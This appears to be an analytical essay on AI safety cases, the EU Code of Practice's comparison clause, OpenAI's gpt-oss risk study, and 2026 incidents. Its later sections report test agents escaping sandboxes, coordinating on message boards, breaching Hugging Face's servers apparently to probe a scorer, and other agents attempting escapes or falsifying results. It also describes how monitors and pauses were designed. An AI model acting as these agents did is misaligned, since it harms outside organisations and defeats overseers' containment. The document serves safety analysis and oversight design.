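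Clymer and colleagues admit that a red team will inevitably miss some threats. They recommend a margin of safety, so that a model counts as harmless only if it is far from the dangerous level. This margin protects well against better tools for the tasks on the list, but much less against an attack that needs a different ability, because the developer has not measured how close the model is to having that ability.

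Small doubts about individual claims also add up. The template treats each claim as true or false, but Goemans and colleagues suggest that assigning probabilities would be more accurate. If the conclusion depends on ten independent claims and the developer is 95% sure of each, it should be only about 60% sure that all ten are true.

### Why inability no longer works for the leading models

Inability arguments were always going to be temporary. Clymer and colleagues rated tests for dangerous capabilities as practical and potentially strong evidence, but thought they would not work for very powerful systems. An AI system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably also have some dangerous abilities. Buhl and colleagues also based their sketch of an early safety case on inability, but did not claim that such a case would be sound.

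On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber security in the company's safety framework. A developer that makes this finding cannot also argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous.

AISI's tests are direct evidence on the same point, because an inability argument has to hold with the safeguards off. AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra after switching off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block cyber misuse. According to The Next Web's report of September 2026, Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Even at 6.3%, ten independent runs would have a nearly even chance of including at least one completed attack.

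Nobody had asked for these attacks, and the targets were outside the scope of the task. The cyber template has no risk model for such cases, because they involve no human attacker. A developer could follow the template carefully and show that non-experts gain little from the model, but never test what the model does when nobody intends an attack.

Inability arguments can still work for weaker models. For Astra, OpenAI said it would give only a small group of testers access to the full cyber capabilities, Axios reported that month. This limit is part of a control argument, and it protects people only as long as the restrictions work.

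### Methods for finding failures that nobody has listed

Safety engineers have several methods for extending the list of known failures. The best established is hazard analysis, in which they study how a system and its surroundings could lead to harm. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how this works for aircraft. Engineers first describe the environment, including the weather, the sensors and the crew, and state what the new system should do. They then look for circumstances in which the system and its environment could together be dangerous, and write safety requirements to deal with them. They analyze each precaution in the same way. If they add fire suppression to an electronics bay, for example, they also have to consider what happens when the suppression system fails.

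According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has happened because engineers failed to check the finished system properly against its safety requirements. The mistakes were in the requirements, which did not deal with every hazard. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, engineers had not dealt with the danger from one faulty sensor. Hazard analysis can find dangerous combinations of working parts, such as the Nimrod's valve and duct, but it is also where even experienced industries make mistakes. It is harder still for a general-purpose AI model, because the developer does not know where customers will use it. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the companies that build products on the model have to do this part of the work.

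Another method is to write down defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a step in the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend Assurance 2.0, a stricter form of safety case that they helped develop, in which support for the top claim should be "indefeasible", meaning roughly that nothing people might still learn would overturn it. A written defeater keeps a doubt visible until somebody answers it, which makes it harder to close a hazard as mere paperwork, as the Nimrod team did. But somebody has to think of the doubt first, and several of the defeaters written into the cyber template, such as the pressure on a company to keep selling a dangerous model, still have no worked-out answer.

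In a dynamic safety case, the developer attaches live measurements to its claims, as the UL 4600 standard for driverless cars calls for, and updates the case as the measurements change. Lee and colleagues describe such a proposal by Cârlan and colleagues, who call the measurements safety performance indicators. An indicator can expose a failure before anyone knows the cause, but the developer has to choose beforehand what to measure. Indicators also come too late for a single irreversible disaster, and a developer cannot measure what people do with a model they have downloaded. At most a tenth of the studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed link claims to monitoring and decisions after release.

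In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) try to bring the setting in which an AI model is used back into the safety case. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The top-level argument is ethical and covers who benefits from the system and who bears the risk. The next argument covers the safety of the whole system, including the people who use it, and the one below that covers each AI model in the system.

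One of their examples comes from intensive care. Hospital rules say a nurse should have a written prescription before giving a drug through a drip. In an emergency, nurses sometimes have to give the drug at once, and the doctor writes the prescription afterwards. Software that refused to proceed without a prescription would follow the rules but could delay urgent treatment. A study of how nurses actually work could reveal this danger, but tests of the AI model alone would not.

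Habli and colleagues also require a separate argument to justify confidence that the list of dangerous scenarios is complete. The developer has to explain how it generated, reviewed and updated the list. This helps reviewers spot a poor search, though even a good search can miss something. The method suits products with a defined use, where engineers can name the ways the product might hurt people. Their example is a satellite system that detects wildfires. The system should miss no more than 5% of the active fires in its images, for instance, and raise no more false alarms than the existing service. The false-alarm requirement is itself a comparison, but it covers only one hazard that the engineers had already identified.

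### The critique by Feakins, Habli and Morgan

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, which Habli also co-wrote, with Feakins and a third researcher, criticises AI safety cases for relying on tests at the point of release. The three add that existing proposals divide a model's life into separate parts, for example with one safety case for its initial training. They think this undermines the main strength of a safety case, which is that it covers the whole system.

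Feakins and colleagues also object to how AI researchers define which dangers count. Clymer and colleagues consider only catastrophes, which they illustrate with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal is a hazard only when it could do that much harm. The question matters for unknown failures because small incidents often give the first warning of large ones. For example, fuel leaks were common on Nimrod aircraft long before one of the planes burned.

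Clymer and colleagues cite Haddon-Cave's criticism of the Nimrod safety case and propose that independent experts write a "risk case" against each AI system, so that the decision resembles a trial. Feakins and colleagues object, less convincingly, that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases, not accompany them, and that the Ministry of Defence rejected the idea. That is a fair point about the idea's history, but a rival team could still be useful, because people paid to find faults are more likely to look for an unlisted one than people paid to finish the document.

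Feakins and colleagues present their own worked safety case. Its top goal is that the AI system does not lead to a catastrophic impact. The case covers the danger that the model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the danger of deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. For both, the developer has to show what it did during development, at release and afterwards.

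In the argument about weapons, the model learns dangerous facts from its training data, which is too large for the developer to remove them all. The developer therefore uses human feedback to train the model to refuse harmful requests. Some harmful requests will still get through, so the developer adds another method, deliberative alignment, to reduce their number. Someone responsible for the risk then decides whether to accept the remaining risk and side effects such as a greater tendency to flatter users.

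This approach has a clear advantage over the cyber template, because removing dangerous material from the training data may also block routes to a weapon that no tester has thought of. But Feakins and colleagues chose their two dangers as examples, and their safety case does not show how a developer would discover a third. They also cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. This is a large improvement, but like any test result, it covers only what the tests could detect.

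### Whether safety engineering transfers to AI

People who recommend safety cases for AI usually defend the method itself by precedent, noting that nuclear power, aviation and other industries already use it. Feakins and colleagues point out that if AI developers borrow the name but none of the techniques, the experience of those industries doesn't support them.

The premise that the method works in those industries is also uncertain, because there is little empirical evidence for it. Even Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, write that industries have adopted them for their "face validity", meaning that the method looks as if it should work.

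Lee and colleagues question how closely AI resembles older technologies. Engineers design an aircraft to a specification and freeze its software after certification, whereas AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. A supplier may also change a model without notifying the companies that build products on it. Lee and colleagues would still have developers write safety cases with the usual layout of claims, arguments and evidence, but state in advance which changes require a new assessment.

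Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the traditional process is difficult to apply to these models, but they think AI companies have borrowed too little from it. None of the company or government frameworks they examined in 2024 mentioned its central parts, such as explicit safety requirements or a separate component to guard against the model's errors. The frameworks relied on red teams and on adjustments to the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to a fox guarding a henhouse. A simple, separate guard is especially useful against unknown failures because it can block a dangerous output even if no one knows why the model produced it, though engineers still have to know which outputs are dangerous.

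Other critics doubt the safety case itself. According to Feakins and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt argued in 2025 that AI companies should publish risk reports instead of safety cases, because safety cases make people reason worse. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risk, collected throughout development. They are describing how people ought to write safety cases, but the Nimrod team also had guidance and still set out to document a conclusion it already believed.

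Bowen and colleagues made a different criticism, also in 2025. They read the Ministry of Defence's standard as requiring only one compelling case, after which testing can stop. Feakins and colleagues have the stronger argument, because the ministry expects its staff to keep reassessing equipment until they retire it.

Some of the borrowed tools fit badly. British safety law requires companies to reduce risks until further precautions would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues note that even a tiny chance of human extinction would make the expected harm appear infinite, and suggest that this rule eases the problem. It is hard to see how, because no precaution is grossly disproportionate to an infinite harm, so a developer following the rule could never establish that it had done enough.

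## Frontier models compared with models already released

Many new AI models are smaller or cheaper versions of a model already on sale. A developer can argue that such a model is safe because it is no more capable than its predecessor, and the European Union's Code of Practice sets conditions for that argument. OpenAI made a related comparison in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download. It assessed marginal risk, the risk a product adds beyond what existing products already make possible, and concluded that gpt-oss added little, partly because other companies had already released models that were nearly as capable. Such an argument can be sound for one release but misleading over a long series, because each release raises the baseline for judging the next.

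### Which models can serve as a reference

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code is a voluntary tool that helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which concerns the most advanced general-purpose models. The experts who led the drafting say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under that chapter, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

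*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) describes a full assessment that a developer must complete before putting such a model on the market. The assessment always covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, the developer works out how the harm could happen, tests the model and decides whether the risk is acceptable. It then reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

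Appendix 2 lets the developer do less if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. The developer makes the comparison separately for each risk, so a model may qualify for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons. To serve as a reference, the older model must meet three conditions:

1. It went on the market before the Code was published, or it has completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received the report.
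2. The developer knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards.
3. The developer has no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

Developers automatically meet the knowledge condition for their own models. For another company's model, they meet it automatically only if they have everything they need to do the full assessment themselves, including the model's parameters. This makes it hard to use a competitor's closed model as a reference.

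The Code's exception for older models resembles the American one for medical devices already on sale in 1976, and is looser than the European railway rules. It matters less as time passes, because new models soon outperform those sold before July 2025. But it covers some capable models. The drafters' statement names OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market at the time. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that tests AI models, notes that Anthropic had treated Claude Opus 4 as possibly past its threshold for biological risk, as a precaution. Anthropic could presumably still use Claude Opus 4 as a reference for a model with the same safeguards, but not for one without them.

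### The three tests for a similar model

Once the developer has a reference, it applies three tests to the new model:

1. **Scenarios.** After looking for risks, the developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the harm to come about.
2. **Scores.** On relevant, lightweight benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may ignore a small increase in ability that adds no material risk.
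3. **Differences.** The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that it could reasonably foresee adding material risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

The test of differences comes close to accepting "no known harm mechanism" in place of evidence that the differences are harmless. It is weaker than the European railway rule, because an AI developer can pass if it knows of no difference that seems likely to add risk. However, the Code also requires the developer to follow a structured process to identify risks, and the rules on testing call for open-ended tests that look for unexpected behaviour.

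The developer must also allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, such as measurement error or missing information about the reference. The margin applies to the scores, the differences and the developer's knowledge of the reference. It does not apply to the test of scenarios, and it is hard to see how anyone could set a margin for a scenario nobody has thought of.

### What the status is worth

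A developer whose model qualifies can skip several duties. It does not have to

- have independent external evaluators test the model for that risk before release,
- give outside evaluators free access to the model for that risk afterwards,
- update its report to the AI Office at least every six months, if the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, or
- publish a summary of the report.

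The developer still has to explain to the AI Office how both models meet the conditions. The Code does not expressly exempt the developer from running its own tests, although it refers to "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the assessment. METR interprets this to mean that the developer may run lighter tests for risks where it has established similarity, but must assess every other risk in full and keep watching for unexpected behaviour. METR cautions that its template may not follow the Code in every detail.

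The exemption from external evaluation is the most questionable. Outside evaluators are useful partly because they may notice a difference the developer has missed. But under Appendix 2, whether they examine the model at all depends partly on the developer's statement that it knows of no such difference.

If the reference later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. This is better than the American rule for medical devices, under which devices whose clearance traced back to the ProteGen sling kept their status after the sling was recalled. But this part of the Code does not require the developer to withdraw the new model during those six months. Other parts may require action sooner. For example, a serious incident with the reference is a reason to revise the new model's report, and a developer that finds the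 risk unacceptable has to restrict or withdraw the model if necessary.

### Two invented models

Suppose a developer has fully assessed a model called Large and now wants to sell Small, which has the same tools and safeguards and was trained the same way. The developer runs three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions | Large | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security challenges | 200 | 42% | 35% |
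| Virology problems | 300 | 38% | 33% |
| Errors in laboratory protocols | 100 | 45% | 46% |

For cyberattacks, Small looks like a clear case. It scored seven points lower than Large, and even allowing for chance, it is unlikely to be more than about three points better. The biological risk is less clear. Small led by one point on the protocol test, but the test had only 100 questions, so Small's true position could be anywhere from about 13 points behind Large to 15 points ahead. A developer that takes the safety margin seriously would write more questions before claiming the status for biology. With 2,000 questions, the uncertainty would shrink to about three points either way.

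Suppose the developer builds Agent, which has the same scores as Large but can also browse the web and run commands on a customer's computer. Agent passes the test of scores because the developer ran the benchmarks without these tools. It fails the test of differences for cyberattacks because the Code lists access to tools as a source of risk. It probably also fails the test of scenarios, since Large can explain to a criminal how to break into a network, but Agent might break in for him or do something harmful that nobody requested. If Agent has no way to contact people, it might still qualify with respect to harmful manipulation.

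The Code handles Agent well because everyone knows that tools affect safety. It would be less useful if the developer had changed a training detail and nobody realised that the change affected safety. An AI model with a hidden fault, like the one that made Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses, could match its reference on every benchmark and qualify.

### Whether comparisons can form a chain

On the most natural reading of the Code, a developer cannot approve a model by comparison with one that was itself approved by comparison. A reference model sold after July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and the six-month rule implies that a model approved by comparison has not. If a developer fully assesses one model and approves a second by comparison with it, a third model approved by comparison must therefore match the first directly. Small increases in risk then cannot build up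 unnoticed, as they can along a chain of medical devices.

However, the Code does not expressly forbid chains, so a developer could argue for a looser reading. The rule on external evaluators has its own exception for similarly safe models, so a developer that used it for the second model could claim to have done everything the full assessment required. The stricter reading is more convincing, because Samwald and colleagues ask signatories to interpret every provision in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risks. The AI Office could settle the question with brief guidance.

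### Which developers use the clause

OpenAI has at least reserved the right to use this exemption. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets the Code and a Californian law on AI safety. It says that when OpenAI reviews the reports on its most capable models every six months, it will not consider an update necessary if a model is similarly safe or safer under Appendix 2.2. The Code grants the exemption only if the model qualifies for every identified risk, a condition that OpenAI's short description leaves out.

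This does not show that OpenAI has claimed the status for any particular model. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a developer has claimed it, because the developer sends its justification to the AI Office and does not have to publish a summary of its report on a model that qualifies.

### OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b as open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A company can add safeguards to a model on its own servers, or withdraw it, but it can't do either to copies that people have downloaded. Users can also train an open-weight model further, for instance to stop it refusing dangerous requests.

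OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company asked about the larger model. The first, about absolute risk, was whether attackers could train the model to reach the High level in OpenAI's safety framework for biological and chemical weapons or for cyberattacks. In biology, a model at that level gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The second question, about marginal risk, was whether releasing the model would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

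To answer them, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. The work had three parts:

1. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused.
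2. For biology, they trained it to search the web and gave it expert data. This included laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors for it to find.
3. For computer security, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, with a browser and the usual tools for testing networks.

They then compared the result with models that were already available.

| Comparison | Reason for including it | How the researchers tested it |
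|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | A closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High | In biology, a version that does not refuse; in security, the ordinary version |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking | Leading open-weight models | In biology only, without malicious training |
| Perplexity Deep Research | Apparently a DeepSeek model with web search | As a guide to what web search adds to an open model |

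In biology, the maliciously trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the company's four tests and did worse on the rest. It was generally the strongest of the open models, though often only slightly. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In external tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with web search.

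Security training made little difference. OpenAI reported that gpt-oss scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level challenges. In simulated networks, where an attacker has to combine several steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but making them on a live system would risk discovery.

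OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, and the company released it.

### How strong the comparison was

The study was much more thorough than a test of the model as released, which would mostly have measured how often it refused. The main weakness in the comparison is that the researchers did not train the other open models to be dangerous, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. If they had, the lead of gpt-oss would probably have been smaller, which would strengthen OpenAI's conclusion.

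The answer about absolute risk is less secure. Wallace and colleagues list several ways in which a real attacker might do better, such as larger datasets, more elaborate tools and practice on real software flaws. They also relied heavily on o3 as a reference. If OpenAI had been wrong to place o3 below High, a slightly lower score than o3's would not have been reassuring. The comparison with human experts and the zero scores in the simulated networks offer some independent support.

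On one of the biology tests, even the original gpt-oss beat the other open models by more than chance would explain. OpenAI also gave no number for how large a lead would have counted as a significant advance and stopped the release, much as the OECD never said how different a modified potato could be and still count as equivalent.

Scores also don't measure how easily people can use a model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that ease of running or training a model could affect its marginal risk. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one runs on systems with 16. If an equally capable rival needed ten such processors, releasing gpt-oss would give many more people access to the same abilities, but a comparison of scores would show no change.

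OpenAI also asked three outside parties, METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, to review the method. It acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked highly urgent. The changes included a new test built from unpublished laboratory protocols, which could not have been in the model's training data.

The EU's tests would probably have led to a different result if OpenAI had tried to use o3 as a safe reference model for gpt-oss. This is only an illustration, because the chapter may not have applied to gpt-oss at all. OpenAI knew o3 well and had sold it before the Code appeared, and gpt-oss mostly scored lower. But the Code's sources of risk include how a developer distributes a model and how easily people can remove its safeguards. OpenAI can monitor or withdraw o3 but has no control over downloaded copies of gpt-oss. This known difference adds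 risk, so gpt-oss would probably have failed the test of differences.

### A baseline that rises with every release

OpenAI at first mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out during the work. According to OpenAI, the newer models were good enough that gpt-oss no longer significantly advanced the state of the art. Their release made gpt-oss look like a smaller addition, although it was no less useful to an attacker than before.

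If each new model is compared only with those already released, small increases in risk can add up to an unacceptable level. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a test of dangerous knowledge, and experts agree that a score of 60 would be unacceptable. If each new open model scores three points more than the last, the seventh scores 61, yet its developer can still truthfully say that it added only three points. Wallace and colleagues write that developers should also consider absolute risk, so that a series of open releases does not reach a high or critical level through small increases.

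In August 2025, OpenAI considered all its released models to be well below High for cyberattacks, so an open model found to be weaker than OpenAI's best cyber model was also below High. In September 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical, the level above High, which meant that a model could be weaker than OpenAI's best and still reach High. Wallace and colleagues had written that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High, and that releasing them safely would then probably need new methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks.

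### Safeguards that depend on what rivals release

Some rules let a developer reduce its precautions because of what another company has released. Under the EU Code, a model is exempt from the security requirements if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain nothing by stealing it. But the downloadable model need not be safe, and its developer need not have signed the Code. The companies behind DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 are not on the Commission's list of signatories, yet a release by any of them could free a signatory from its security duties for a weaker model.

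The reasoning also covers only theft, but the security requirements include checks for tampering with training data and precautions against sabotage by insiders. If somebody tampered with a model that a hospital relies on, the hospital could suffer even if a better free model existed.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a similar clause. It allowed OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival released a highly capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI first had to confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are sensible, but they still tie the minimum level of protection to the least careful company. If several developers adopted the same clause, one reckless release could justify weaker safeguards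 at all of them.

One remedy is to measure risk against a baseline from a fixed date. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework defines the second of its three levels of biological and chemical risk by how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. A rival's release in 2026 cannot change that baseline. In the example of the seven models, the last model would have the same baseline as the first. A fixed baseline helps only if the developer also acts on the result, for example by refusing to release an open model whose risk is far above the baseline.

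### Whether withholding a model prevents harm

Defenders of marginal-risk comparisons reply that a company achieves little by withholding what people can already get elsewhere. If Kimi K2 is free to download, an attacker who cannot get gpt-oss will use Kimi K2 instead, while everyone else loses a useful product. OpenAI reports that the larger gpt-oss model nearly matched o3 on a test of health questions, and suggests that open models could be especially valuable in global health, where privacy and cost matter.

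For a single company that decides late, this reply is largely correct. Suppose five equally good open models exist, and 100 people a year would use one of them to attempt something dangerous. If one company had withheld its model, perhaps 95 of the 100 would have used another and five would have given up. Each company can therefore say that its own release accounts for only five attempts. But if all five had withheld their models, most of the 100 attempts might never have happened. The five companies' assessments add up to only 25 attempts and leave out the other 75.

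The first company to release a model at a new level of ability also cannot use this reply, because nothing comparable is available yet. The reply does not justify an open release either when the only comparable model is closed. The owner of a closed model can block dangerous requests or withdraw the model after an incident, so attackers do not have free access to its abilities. If a second company then releases an open model of equal ability, attackers gain permanent access to abilities that the first company could still have taken away.

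## AI agents that left their test environments in 2026

The EU Code of Practice and OpenAI's study of gpt-oss mostly address whether a model is safe to release. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task by itself, using software tools.) The agents ran mainly on a model that OpenAI never planned to release, and OpenAI had checked the test environment and considered it secure. The harm came from the testing, so a comparison made at release would have come too late.

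### The attack on Hugging Face

To measure its models' hacking skills, OpenAI gave them ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string. It switched off the safeguards used in its products because they would have hidden what the models could do. It relied instead on sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept the agents off the internet and away from one another.

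The trouble had started two months earlier, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report from OpenAI explain:

- **12 May.** During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents on an internal server.
- **26 May.** Agents reach the internet. At about this time an internal team notices some of the activity.
- **27 June.** Responders trace a security alert to agents in an ExploitGym test that are exchanging messages. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop.
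- **5 July.** After the server fails, responders find that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI closes the routes it knows about and resumes testing on 7 July.
- **8 July.** Agents set up a new message board and get back onto the internet.
- **11 to 13 July.** Agents break into Hugging Face.
- **20 July.** OpenAI connects its agents with the attack, which Hugging Face had disclosed four days earlier.

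The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also misused accounts belonging to customers of other companies. OpenAI says its own customers' data were not affected. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

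Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, report in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many of the agents had exercises that were impossible to solve. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board.

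The two accounts differ on the motive. OpenAI says one of the agents' main motives was to look up solutions. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI's automatic scorer worked. Many already had the right answers but believed the scorer would check how they had found them. The scorer made no such check, so on either account the attack gained them nothing.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigation did not cover the incidents during training in May, so OpenAI is the only public source on those early warnings. METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident,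 METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### Why OpenAI thought the tests were safe

OpenAI relied mainly on its sandbox, which it says it had "tested and validated". The controls were meant to prevent unauthorised connections and let staff see what a model did on the network. According to the technical report, they balanced security with usefulness "based on OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time". The report's description of the sandbox does not explain how OpenAI validated it or mention a written analysis of whether agents with these skills could get out.

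OpenAI also does not say how much experience with earlier models influenced its confidence. Such experience would have been a poor guide. The research model behind most of the attack was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, another model in the tests, but OpenAI called it highly persistent. Comparing the two by size would not have revealed this trait, which affected safety.

OpenAI's rules may not have required an explicit analysis. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before deployment for models at the High level, but only models at the Critical level also need them during development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company concentrated its monitoring on employees' use of its models and on major training runs, which it considered the highest-risk work. The monitors that read a model's reasoning did not run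 on the tests that led to the attack.

Resuming testing on 7 July is the clearest example of treating the absence of a known failure mode as safety. OpenAI had closed the routes it had found, but the agents found another within about a day. By then it had as much warning as the RAF did after years of fuel leaks and a ruptured duct on another Nimrod. But the leaders who handled the July alert did not understand the significance of the agents' messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

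A more determined search for vulnerabilities might have changed the decision. After the attack, OpenAI cut most of the connections between its research systems and the internet, then set teams of agents to attack the services that remained. The agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The same search might have found less in June, since OpenAI may have used weaker models then. Still, the result suggests the earlier validation gave little evidence of what a capable group of agents could do.

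### What the published risk lists had foreseen

OpenAI had already listed the general danger. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracked hacking ability as an established risk, and named long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards as research areas where the company did not yet know how harm might occur. Researchers had known for about a decade that AI systems sometimes cheat to get a high score, which they call reward hacking.

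In its technical report, OpenAI calls the coordination among agents with separate tasks "unexpected" and describes the attack as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. OpenAI trains some models to work together through an official tool, and believes this training taught them to look for partners even without the tool. METR found that some agents risked their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group. Testing one agent at a time cannot show what hundreds can do together, just as Waymo's crash rate per mile did not show what would happen when hundreds of cars sent requests for help at once.

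One of the investigators, a specialist in AI risk, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was "absolutely wild" and a major warning shot. Given that reaction from a specialist, it would be unfair to say that OpenAI should have predicted the whole sequence. But OpenAI did not need to predict the coordination to stop the tests, because it already had evidence in June that agents were crossing boundaries.

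The rules also covered models in testing less fully than released models. On 28 May, two days after agents first reached the internet, OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework. According to OpenAI, it covers models released to outsiders and, "in some cases", internal models that might circumvent oversight. A company can therefore identify the right danger but not apply its rules to the internal testing where that danger first appears.

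### Similar incidents elsewhere

Other organisations reported similar behaviour in 2026. The table uses a July report by Anadolu Agency, headlines listed in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, and later reports in EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*.

| Who disclosed it | What happened | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude models breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests | Anadolu Agency |
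| Anthropic | Claude took unintended actions against outside organisations, including some US government websites | EdexLive |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of test runs | Asianet Newsable |
| UK AISI | Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted attacks in 19 instances | Constellation Research |

Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* also names Google among the companies with reports of AI misbehaviour. The Decoder reports that METR has recorded 44 cases in which large developers' agents did something their users did not want, escaped from a test or falsified results.

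Anthropic's 1.5% figure counts attempted escapes, not successful ones. At that rate, a developer that ran 10,000 such tests would expect about 150 attempts, so a sandbox has to withstand far more of them than a single successful test would suggest.

Failures can also appear when employees use a model for ordinary work. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI had trained for long tasks and given to a limited number of staff. The model took unwanted actions that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring before restoring limited use. It explained that a test should resemble real use, including how long the model works. The European railway rules place the same condition on a reference system.

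### Pauses in training and testing

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests on 20 July and all work with the research model by 25 July. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.) It also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. The company also attributed these delays to early evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for hacking.

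OpenAI now monitors all training and tests in which its most capable models use tools. If the monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring needs roughly a fifth as much computing power as the monitored activity.

OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack through the new system, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The result is encouraging, but the test was not independent because the company had used what it learned from the attack to improve its monitors.

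On 20 September a model that OpenAI was training got past the restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. So the monitoring worked on a case OpenAI had not seen before, although the containment had failed again. The company halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. It has since built a "Control Room" that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a command.

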